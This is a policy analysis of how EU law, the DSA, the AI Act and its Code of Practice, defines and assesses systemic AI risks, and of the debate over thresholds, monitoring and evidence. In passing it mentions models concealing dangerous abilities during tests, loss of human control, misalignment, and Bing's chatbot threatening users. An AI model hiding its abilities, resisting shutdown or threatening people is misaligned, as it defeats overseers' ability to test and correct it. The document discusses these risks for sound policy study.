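Article 34 mostly lists things that a society wants to protect, which change slowly, whereas Annex III lists uses of a technology, and new uses keep appearing. Every danger in the 2023 essay that concerns elections, privacy or health fits somewhere in Article 34, whatever product causes the harm. Companies must assess "any systemic risks", so an assessment has to include the article's four groups but is not limited to them.

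*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards, 2025) concludes that the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does, mainly because of this breadth. Large-scale discrimination and systematic factual error may fall outside the AI Act's definition, which is limited to risks specific to the most advanced models. Factual error, for example, also occurs in weaker models. The two laws can also overlap. According to CMPF, a research centre on media pluralism, when a company builds a general-purpose model into a very large platform or search engine, complying with the Digital Services Act's risk duties counts as complying with the AI Act's, unless there are further risks that the Digital Services Act does not cover.

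Because the law's wording is broad, the company has to decide what it means. "Negative effects on civic discourse" could refer to false election dates, to rudeness, or to local newspapers losing readers because a chatbot summarises their reporting. A company that addresses only the first has some grounds to say it has complied. "Recruitment" is a clearer term, because an employer can hardly dispute that it covers ranking job applicants.

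### The first published assessments

The first large batch of reports came out in November 2024 and provides some evidence of how companies use this freedom. In a joint statement from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), wary civil society groups asked for enough detail to check that the assessments were more than a "tick box" exercise. They particularly wanted to know how the findings had influenced the design of the services.

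Every platform except Wikipedia received a negative evaluation in its audit under the Digital Services Act, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments*. Auditors check compliance with a whole chapter of duties, of which risk assessment is only one, and a negative opinion does not measure harm. Most firms still showed that they had reduced the potential of their services to worsen systemic risks. Almost all of them used the same three auditors, but the companies' reporting periods differed, so readers could not tell which platform had done best.

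Liberties and EPD, two European organisations that work on civil liberties and democracy, studied the first round of reports on Facebook, Instagram, Google Search, YouTube, TikTok and X. They welcomed the effort that the platforms had put into methods for identifying risks, and looked for gaps in how the reports covered civic debate and elections. A year later, *From First to Second Iteration*, their review of the second round, still called on platforms to trace risks to the structure of their services, consider civic debate outside election campaigns, and publish measurable indicators that outsiders could use to check whether the countermeasures work. Without such indicators, readers can learn everything a company did about false election claims and still not know whether fewer people saw them.

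Article 35 requires the European Board for Digital Services, in which national regulators work with the Commission, to draw the reports together each year, identify and assess the most prominent and recurrent risks, and set out best practices. The Board's first report appeared in late 2025, after what *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) describes as twelve months of combing through the companies' documents. It covered mental health, the protection of minors and the effects of generative AI on platforms. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online* mentions one notable countermeasure, software that detects emojis used as code for selling drugs.

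Assessments of that report diverge. According to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms*, the Commission considered the platforms' risk management generally effective, which is the closest thing to an official reply to the critics. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critical study of the report, finds that the Board identified risks without assessing them or examining how prominent or recurrent they were across services or countries. The Board also listed countermeasures without judging whether they were reasonable, proportionate or effective, so it could not identify best practices. If the study is right, the Commission's favourable view has little support, because a list of unevaluated measures cannot show that they work.

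Defenders of monitoring can answer that the critics could examine the companies' assessments only because the law forced companies to publish them. They can add that companies must do this every year, which gives regulators repeated chances to demand better. But the second round suggests that improvement isn't automatic. The critics want the Commission to clarify what methods it expects companies to use in their assessments, and the Board to set clearer benchmarks.

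Benchmarks would have their own drawbacks. DSA Observatory's *The DSA's Systemic Risk Framework* summarises a discussion in which participants wondered how anyone could condense such broad categories into meaningful measures, and whether defining systemic risk early would limit the law's potential. Many preferred to keep the concept fairly open so that the law could adapt. A company that knows exactly which figures it must report has little reason to look for other problems, and the case for monitoring in 2023 was that the important problem might be one nobody had thought to list.

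## The case for capability thresholds and a short list of severe risks

Yearly monitoring suits harms that a society can tolerate while it learns to correct them. If a search engine gives voters a wrong registration deadline, for example, somebody notices, and the company can correct the answer before the next election. But next year's report would come too late if a model helped somebody release a dangerous pathogen, so supporters of capability thresholds want companies to test models for a few dangers of this kind before releasing them.

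### Why a few dangers come first

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compare AI with older dangerous industries. Aviation and nuclear power became safer gradually as engineers learned from accidents, which works only if the accidents are small enough to learn from. Some harms from advanced AI could be irreversible or global, such as an attack with an AI-designed biological weapon, or people losing control of autonomous systems. Models may also gain new abilities quickly and unpredictably, before anyone has built adequate safeguards. Unlike aircraft, they may even conceal a dangerous ability during a test.

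In the formula *N* × *p* × *s*, the wasted trips to the pharmacy added up because *N*, the number of uses, was very large. With a biological weapon, the severity *s* matters most, and one use of the model may be enough to cause a catastrophe. A regulator could not measure a reliable incident rate until several catastrophes had happened.

These dangers also grow with capability. A weak model can cause minor harm, such as sending someone to a closed pharmacy, but it cannot guide a novice through making a nerve agent. A company can therefore learn a lot about these dangers by testing the model before customers use it. In a *human uplift study*, for instance, researchers give one group the model and another group ordinary tools, then compare how far each gets with a task. It is much harder to design a test that shows whether millions of users will stop checking the model's answers.

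Even if a model can explain how to grow a pathogen, the danger still depends on who has access to the model, what they want, and whether they can get hold of a laboratory. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes capability as an imperfect proxy for risk, and the computing power used to train a model as a weaker one, though still useful for identifying which models deserve a closer look.

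### The figure of 10^25

Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A machine performing a billion billion of them per second would need almost four months to reach the threshold. A company can estimate the total from its training plan, without waiting for experts to agree on a test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls the figure the most concrete of the Act's ways to identify models with systemic risk.

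A provider whose model crosses the compute threshold must notify the Commission. According to Carey, it may then argue that the model's specific characteristics keep it from posing a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could do this with ESM3, a biology model trained with about a tenth of the threshold compute. It bases this partly on the specialised data that ESM3 takes in and produces.

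Hacker and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on systemic risk, read Article 51 as requiring a systemic risk, as the Act defines it, in addition to high-impact capabilities. On that reading, a model that crosses the capability threshold doesn't automatically fall under Article 51.

The number of models above the threshold has risen quickly. In July 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds* identified one model available in the EU that had officially crossed it and a few others, such as GPT-4, that probably had. By April 2025 there were about 30, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165.

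This growth worried the independent experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. In their statement accompanying the final text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they explain that they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, but its threshold is a fixed number, so a model that crossed it in 2024 stays above it however far behind newer models it falls. The chairs warned that the threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, many of them far from the frontier.

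One company may release several models a year, so hundreds of models may come from fewer providers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* also cautions that its totals don't directly give the number of models the Act covers. But a safety process written for a dozen of the richest AI companies could be a heavy burden for a smaller firm whose model is two years behind theirs.

The chairs suggested that the Commission could raise the threshold, give providers a quick way to contest the presumption, or develop thresholds that measure something other than computing power. Raising the threshold would help only for a while, because about 81 models will exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, according to the same forecast. The chairs also asked the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. That request concerns more than the number of companies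 covered, because it would limit the risks that even the largest provider has to look for.

### How a risk gets on to the list

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code appeals to companies because regulators will presume that providers that follow it comply with the Act. Other providers must prove their compliance in some other way.

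Before a signatory places a model on the market, it has to identify the systemic risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. Measure 2.1 of the Code governs the identification, and it combines a fixed list with an open search. The fixed list contains four *specified* risks, which every signatory must assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons:** the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more damaging.
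- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, for example against power or water supplies.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables somebody to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of powerful decision-makers, as part of a strategy.

The open search covers risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The company compiles its own list of what could go wrong in these five areas. It must draw on the Code's examples, which include major accidents, loss of privacy, damage to democratic processes and the concentration of power. It must also consider past incidents, what it has learned from monitoring its models after release, and any relevant information from the AI Office, the Commission body that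 supervises these providers.

The company then examines the nature and sources of each risk on its list. Under Appendix 1, a systemic risk must meet the AI Act's definition, including the link to high-impact capabilities.

Six further characteristics count in favour of including a risk. Three of them are that the risk grows with the model's capabilities, that it strikes quickly, and that its damage is difficult or impossible to reverse. Much the same features make people worry about biological weapons. Another is that the risk grows with the model's reach, so the number of users also matters. The Code does not explain how to weigh a risk that spreads widely but slowly, such as a gradual loss of skills, against one that strikes quickly.

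A company that leaves a risk off its initial list need not write scenarios for it, test for it or set a limit. But the company must report to the AI Office on how it identified risks, and the office can question an omission.

### From scenario to decision

Suppose a company is assessing harmful manipulation. Under Measure 2.2 it writes *scenarios*, descriptions of how the risk could turn into harm. In one, a political group might connect the model to thousands of social media accounts, which hold long, friendly conversations with undecided voters. The company gathers evidence, tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. Its testers must be at least as good at getting results out of the model as the people who might misuse it.

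Measure 4.1 requires the company to divide each specified risk into *tiers*. The tiers must be measurable and defined by what the model can do, and they must include at least one that the model has not reached. In a hypothetical set of tiers for manipulation, a model at the lowest tier might change people's minds about as often as a printed leaflet does, one at the middle tier might match an experienced canvasser, and one at the top tier might outperform an experienced canvasser in every EU language. The company sets out in advance which safeguards each tier requires and estimates when one of its models will reach the next tier.

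The company then compares its results with the tiers and adds a safety margin to allow for tests that understate the model's ability, later improvements, and users who get round the safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the company to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the process.

If tiers are unsuitable for a risk found in the open search, the company may use other criteria. This concession is sensible, since nobody has a scale for damage to civic debate, but it also means that the company applies the loosest test to the risks that are hardest to measure.

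Each company decides how much risk is acceptable, but it must do so in advance. CSET considers this a safeguard because the company cannot then quietly relax its standards just before a launch. It can still change them earlier. The Code allows companies to revise their safety frameworks, which contain these standards, as long as they record each change and the reasons for it and send the new version to the AI Office. The public may never see the revision, because companies have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET regrets this limit.

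### False content, manipulation and overreliance

Helberger and Diakopoulos named factual mistakes, overreliance and disinformation among the dangers of ChatGPT in 2023. The Code treats them very differently.

| Risk | Place in the Code | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| False content | An example for the open search | Consider it, but may then leave it off the list |
| Tendency to "hallucinate" or produce misinformation | A possible source of systemic risk | Take it into account when examining risks |
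| Large-scale manipulation | One of the four specified risks | Always assess it, with measurable tiers |
| Overreliance | Not named | Nothing, unless the company raises it itself |

The case of the hundred thousand voters with the wrong registration deadline shows where the gaps are. Nobody set out to deceive them, so it is not harmful manipulation. It fits under false content and democratic processes, so a company would come across it in the open search. But weaker models also get dates wrong, probably more often, so the company could reasonably conclude that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. A more cautious company could argue that people believe an advanced model more readily, and keep the risk on its list. The Code's wording gives some support to both positions.

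Overreliance is even less certain to come up. The closest entries in the Code are "lack of performance reliability" and "inappropriate use of the model", which covers using it for tasks that do not suit its abilities. Neither describes a patient who asks a usually reliable chatbot a suitable question about two medicines, gets a wrong answer, and believes it. Emotional dependence is more likely to come up, because public mental health is one of the examples for the open search.

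### The dispute over the optional list

An earlier version of the Code required less of companies. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025), which the chairs published in March 2025, committed companies to "selecting" systemic risks for further assessment. An appendix listed risks for potential consideration, which included risks to privacy, freedom of expression and democratic processes, and risks from false content, according to Tech Policy Press' *Human rights are universal not optional*. The chairs had moved discrimination to this optional list from the compulsory list in the previous draft.

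The drafters had three main reasons for the change. According to 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), an open letter from a children's rights organisation and other groups, they wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. They also thought that risks to rights arise more clearly in finished products than in models, and that other laws dealt with those risks better. Finally, they argued that a systemic risk must legally result from high-impact capabilities, and that discrimination is not limited to the most advanced models.

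The politicians who had negotiated the AI Act objected. In their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues, 2025), they told the responsible member of the Commission that voluntary assessment of these risks "was never the intention". They accused the drafters of confusing which models the heavier duties apply to with which risks must be assessed. Capability or reach determines the first, but the provider of any model that qualifies must assess every systemic risk it may pose, including those to rights and democracy.

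The Act's wording does not settle the matter. Its definition links risk to high-impact capabilities, which favours the drafters, and the negotiators' letter does not quote that part. But the definition also includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. The letter also cites recital 110, part of the Act's introductory text, which gives bias, disinformation and harm to democratic processes as examples.

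The practical argument for leaving rights to other laws is weaker. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) examines those laws one by one. The Digital Services Act's risk duties apply to a model's provider only if it also runs a very large platform or search engine. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do cover recruitment software, but they require the software's maker to manage only the risks it can reduce through the product's design or by giving users adequate technical information. If the bias comes from the underlying model, redesigning the recruitment software may not remove it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, compared models to car engines, for which regulators set safety standards instead of separately certifying every vehicle that contains the engine.

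CDT also disputed the claim that such risks have nothing to do with capability. It cited research in which larger language models understood African American English better than smaller ones, yet showed more prejudice against speakers of the dialect. A company therefore cannot rule out without testing that a more capable model will discriminate more, though one such result does not show that discrimination generally grows with capability.

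If a company did not select an optional risk, it would not have had to define tiers for that risk, including an unacceptable one, and outside assessors would not have had to examine it. 5Rights Foundation and its co-signatories feared that companies would choose which risks to consider instead of searching for them. They added that almost none of the companies' existing frameworks seriously addressed human rights or child sexual abuse material, so a Code built on those frameworks would have the same gap.

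Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, criticised the draft from the other direction. In its comment *EU AI Act* (2025), it objected that the draft enshrined "two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk" and worried about the effect on smaller organisations.

The final text of July 2025 requires companies to look for risks of all five types, drawing on examples that include discrimination, false content and child sexual abuse material. The chairs kept their legal argument, however, by making a link to high-impact capabilities an essential characteristic of any systemic risk. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose ai code of practice* reports that Brando Benifei, who had led the negotiations for the Parliament, welcomed the provisions on fundamental rights. But he and other members complained that the Commission had allowed weaker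 rules on risk assessment and last-minute cuts to public transparency.

The Commission has since described the duties fairly broadly. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that when the Commission announced the start of enforcement in July 2026, it included threats to fundamental rights, alongside cybersecurity, manipulation and loss of control, among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. A summary in a news report is weak evidence of how the AI Office will treat a company that has searched for such threats and left them off its list.

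### A name for uncertainty

Carey makes a more basic objection, to the term "systemic risk" itself. In finance, it fairly clearly refers to one institution's failure spreading to others that depend on it, as in the 2008 crisis, and economists can study past cases. The systemic risks of general-purpose models are largely speculative, and many would arise from how a model interacts with society rather than from a chain of failures inside a system. Carey concludes that in the AI Act the term serves mainly as a proxy for uncertainty about what these models will do, and that it leaves companies to define much of what it covers.

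The objection is stronger against some parts of the Code than others. "Risks to society as a whole" fits Carey's description well, because a company has to supply nearly all of the meaning. CBRN weapons are much better defined, and specialists can at least argue about what a novice would need to know to make one. This is a good reason to begin with a short list, but such a list favours risks that are easy to define, which may not be the ones that do the most harm.

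Carey also points to a gap in how the Act treats models and systems. The Act recognises systemic risk only in models, but people mostly encounter a model as part of a product, and that product may cause the harm. The product may escape serious oversight unless it has a use on the high-risk list.

### What companies promise to look for

The drafters want to build on existing practice, so it matters what that practice is. Stelling and colleagues, at the research organisation SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

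Most of the companies scored close to zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Their frameworks focused on categories chosen in advance, such as CBRN weapons and cyber offence, and lacked a process for detecting new threats. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity, and some had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

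The study has limits that its authors acknowledge. It scores written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The scoring also involves judgment, and a standard from the nuclear industry may be too demanding for a field this young. Still, the low scores on unknown risks are what one would expect if a short list draws attention away from dangers that aren't on it.

The Code requires more than companies promised in these frameworks, including open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for unexpected behaviour instead of working through prepared questions. But companies do this testing as part of analysing risks they have already identified. If overreliance, say, becomes a problem only once millions of people have grown used to a model, the company will probably have to learn of it from monitoring after release, incident reports, or the AI Office.

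## The case for waiting for evidence and strengthening society's defences

Lists of risks, yearly monitoring and capability thresholds all depend on predicting what might go wrong. Some researchers think such predictions are a poor basis for restricting a technology. They would regulate harms that have already appeared, and otherwise help hospitals, power companies and electoral authorities cope when something fails.

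The best-known version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed whole economies but took decades to do so. Narayanan was still defending this view in October 2026, in The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power*.

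### Slow adoption and existing law

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three stages in the spread of AI. Researchers invent methods, companies build products with them, and people and organisations change their habits, which takes much longer. They expect most benefits and harms to come in the last stage. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign their factories around production lines first. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

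Adoption should be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in tests it could rely on diagnoses doctors had already made. Existing law also slows adoption. American regulators supervise medical devices whether or not they contain AI, and aviation authorities hold AI to the same safety standards as everything else on an aircraft. The self-driving car company Cruise fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo largely because it lost its licence.

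The sepsis tool is an imperfect example, though, because hospitals were already using it when its failures became known. Private use is a bigger problem for the argument, because someone who asks a chatbot at home whether two medicines are safe together doesn't need a purchasing committee's approval, and no medical regulator supervises the conversation.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, accept that new capabilities now reach users immediately, but reply that having access to a capability does not mean using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. But they say that companion apps and "AI psychosis", a label for delusions that chatbots seem to reinforce, took most observers by surprise. Neither depended on an organisation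 changing how it worked.

Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of social media raises a further doubt. When a self-driving car crashes, people can usually see which product failed, and the company's reputation suffers immediately. But researchers still disagree about what recommendation algorithms have done to society, and Narayanan and Kapoor say regulators were slow to act. A chatbot's effect on civic debate looks more like the social media case. If governments wait for clear evidence of that kind of harm, they may wait a very long time.

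### When a risk is speculative

Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if its true size might be zero and further research could settle the question. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements settled whether it would. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no observation made today could show whether it will happen. In catastrophic *misalignment*, an advanced AI system causes disaster by acting against its makers' or users' intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this risk speculative, like that of the asteroid.

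They give two reasons for not basing restrictions on such risks. First, nobody has the records or the exact model needed to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, whereas an insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Experts' estimates vary by orders of magnitude, so a cost-benefit calculation can give almost any result. Second, they make the political argument that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject.

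*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, rejects both the slow-adoption thesis and giving speculative risks low priority. The group is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. Scott Alexander, a co-author, treats *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as a central point of disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in their guide that better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the system, such as law, institutions and the time it takes to test things on people. They admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

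The asteroid comparison also leaves out timing. Astronomers had seven years and good telescopes. Research may eventually show whether advanced AI could escape human control, but it may not do so before companies build systems for which the answer matters.

The case for waiting is compatible with rules on harms that already exist, a point made about misinformation and deepfakes in a review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, inequality, the loss of social trust and the decline of the free press will be far more important than catastrophic risks. The ban on nudification apps would easily pass their test, because the harm was well known before legislators acted.

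### Coping with harm from any source

They instead recommend *resilience*, the capacity to absorb and recover from harm, whatever its source. Bengio and colleagues divide resilience into resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering from it and adapting afterwards.

Suppose criminals attack a hospital with AI-written ransomware, software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. Requiring staff to confirm each login on a second device may keep the attackers out. If they get in, a network divided into separate sections can contain the infection while backup systems keep the wards running. The hospital can then restore its records from copies stored offline, without paying. These precautions work equally well against ransomware that a person wrote.

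The same principle applies to biological attacks, though the precautions differ. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, disease surveillance can detect an outbreak early, and stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics can limit the damage. An electoral authority can likewise protect voters from wrong registration deadlines, whether they come from a chatbot or a neighbour, by posting the correct date to every household.

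Narayanan and Kapoor prefer such defences to safeguards inside the model because a model often lacks information about how its output will be used. If somebody asks for a persuasive email, the model has no information to establish whether it will be used to advertise shoes or steal passwords. An email filter has a better chance of detecting misuse because it can check incoming messages for suspicious patterns.

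They object to lists of high-risk areas for a related reason. Hiring, for example, includes both rejecting applicants automatically and turning scanned CVs into text, and the difference in risk between these two tasks may be larger than the difference between hiring and insurance. The AI Act partly addresses this objection by exempting narrow procedural tasks.

The journalist Derek Thompson, who discusses whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), accepts much of the economic argument but not the conclusion about safety. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), he thinks that dangers unknown even to developers justify extraordinary government action. The reply concedes that attackers do not have to wait for slow organisational change. Its case against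 restrictions depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability.

Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts activity because of anticipated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. A duty to hold back a model that reaches a capability threshold does the first two. The EU's version does not bypass ordinary lawmaking, because the AI Act went through Parliament and the member states.

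They add that restrictions gain little time, since openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones. They have little objection to voluntary testing before release, though, because a few months can be valuable if defenders use them.

Their best evidence comes from cybersecurity. Tools that find software flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and defenders have made good use of them. Biology may be different. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage there and that AI could increase it.

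Resilience measures also lack evidence and funding. Bengio and colleagues found little research on whether they work against AI-related harm, so people who demand evidence before restricting AI would be spending public money on defences that nobody has properly tested for that purpose. They can fairly answer that offline backups and vaccine stockpiles are useful anyway. Funding is the harder problem, because the benefits are spread so widely that no single company or agency has much reason to pay. The UK's AI Security Institute set aside up to £4 million for grants to protect societal systems, while private investment in generative AI came to $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of several causes that will share it.

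Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the American federal government isn't known for its competence at strengthening society's defences, which requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies. Restricting a few AI companies is easier. This may be the biggest practical weakness in their proposal, because a government that neither restricts the models nor pays for the defences leaves society no better protected.

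### What "evidence-based" should mean

Almost everyone in this debate wants policy to rest on evidence, but they disagree about what a government should do when there is too little of it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that requiring strong evidence before regulating can delay rules that would produce that evidence.

Casper and colleagues' first premise is that the existing evidence is skewed. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users in early 2023, the company patched the problem but never published a report on its causes. Researchers also tend to study what they can measure easily, and a good safety record can mislead them, as it misled the engineers of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which had flown nine times before it exploded. AI companies employ or fund many of the people who study AI. Tobacco and fossil fuel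 companies once called for more research to delay regulation, and Casper and colleagues see a risk that AI companies will do the same.

The second premise is that *substantive* rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, differ from *process* rules, which govern how developers work. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a required nutrition label is a process rule. A lack of evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because they can produce that evidence. The paper lists fifteen such measures for AI, including registration of advanced models, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Of the seven jurisdictions it compared in February 2025, only the EU required developers to monitor their models after release and report the results.

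The paper's targets included a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, who wanted "highly committal" policy to meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues found its recommendations too vague to act on, and complained that five of its authors had not disclosed ties to industry. Bommasani's group has since become more specific, and now discloses such ties. It wants policy that is guided by evidence and helps produce it faster. It says governments should encourage testing before release, require companies to publish more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release, and protect independent researchers, who risk a ban or a lawsuit when they break a company's terms of use to test its safeguards. Most of these measures would count as process regulation, so the two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests.

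Bommasani's group wants policymakers to concentrate on *marginal risk*, the risk that AI adds to that of existing technologies such as search engines. When people ask a chatbot about two medicines, for example, the marginal risk is the number harmed by its answers minus the number who would have been harmed by searching the web instead. This comparison stops people blaming AI for an old problem, but it requires measuring both numbers. The chatbot's provider holds much of the data for the first, and perhaps nobody has collected data for the second. The comparison is weakest for harms that develop slowly or have no precedent. The group also doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be before a restriction is justified, and it acknowledges that methods for judging evidence about AI are still immature.

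Casper and colleagues' argument is weakest on the work it would impose on companies. They call the burden of registering a model practically negligible, which is plausible, but an independent risk assessment is a much larger job. The EU Code's drafters worried about imposing such work on smaller companies. A process rule is also less neutral between risks than the paper suggests, because a company that must assess its risks still has to decide which ones to assess, and under the Code it may leave out false content.

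Companies may also write reports that reveal as little as possible, particularly if a court might read them. Casper and colleagues propose letting courts compare a company's documents with its competitors', so that an unusually thin report would count against the company. None of the seven jurisdictions had adopted this idea.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Technology policy researcher David Collingridge argued in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* that people can easily change a technology while it is new but cannot yet foresee its effects. By the time they know the effects, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

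The first half of the dilemma supports waiting, but the second half suggests that waiting may make intervention more disruptive. In November 2022 a regulator could have demanded changes to ChatGPT with little disruption. A similar demand today could affect every product that runs on the same model. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations take decades to adopt AI fully, governments still have time to act on workplace use. They have much less time to act on private use, because hundreds of millions of people have already formed habits.

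Rules can become entrenched too. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that regulation may freeze product categories and business models before anyone knows which ones will last. The EU needed an amending law to postpone its rules for high-risk AI systems. Companies that have paid to comply with a rule may also defend it because it keeps out competitors.

Reversible measures ease the dilemma because a government can adopt them before it knows their effects and drop them if they turn out to be a mistake. A reporting duty can have an expiry date, for example, and a company can release a model to a few thousand users before releasing it to everyone. But somebody has to check the results and have the power to act on them. The Commission has that power over the high-risk list, but it cannot check the results of rules that do not yet apply.

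A company can delay publishing a model's weights, but it cannot take them back once it has released them. This favours caution before a release, although delay also deprives researchers and defenders of a useful tool. Similarly, if nobody recorded how often people acted on bad medical advice before chatbots existed, that baseline cannot be measured now. A government waiting for evidence of marginal risk therefore has good reason to start measuring before it decides whether to regulate.

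## Can societal risks be predicted before release?

People who favor holding back a dangerous model assume that tests before release can reveal the danger, while those who prefer to wait for evidence after release assume that such tests mostly cannot. Both sides can find support because "prediction" covers several tasks. A company can try to predict a model's general performance, its specific abilities, and what people will do with it. Societal risk depends heavily on what people do with the model, which forecasters have the weakest record of predicting.

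### General performance, specific abilities and use

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues described this contrast in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), nine months before ChatGPT's release. They worked at Anthropic, which now makes the Claude models.

Developers measure a model's general performance by its *loss*, or how badly it predicts text. When they increase the data, the computing power and the number of parameters (the learned numbers inside the model) together, loss falls along a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes, over several orders of magnitude. A company can therefore train a few small models and estimate the loss of a much larger one. Ganguli and colleagues argue that this predictability makes large models a safer investment and so speeds up their development.

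Specific abilities improved much less regularly. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% with 13 billion parameters and 80% with 175 billion. Tests of the small versions alone would have given little reason to expect a large one to add. The paper compares this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to forecast than a particular day. Addition is a tiny part of what a language model does, so accuracy at it can change abruptly while average performance changes smoothly.

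An ability can also go unnoticed because nobody has prompted the model for it. The game AI Dungeon used GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic. The game's intended purpose was about as clear as a provider could make it, yet players had access to nearly everything GPT-3 could do.

To show how a harmful ability might appear unannounced, the researchers asked language models to predict which defendants in a Florida county would reoffend. They think nobody should use a language model for this. The largest model was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% of COMPAS, a scoring tool for the same task. When the prompt included the defendant's race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, a wider gap than COMPAS's 1.92. (The model made fewer such errors overall,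 and the researchers caution that court data of this kind contain many errors and biases.)

### How forecasts have held up since

Forecasters now regularly predict specific model abilities, and their accuracy is published. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. Forecasters expected 60% on a test of simple computer tasks, and models reached 72.6%. Their largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, which they underestimated by 20 percentage points. One benchmark is weak evidence, but cyber offence is among the risks for which an underestimate would matter most.

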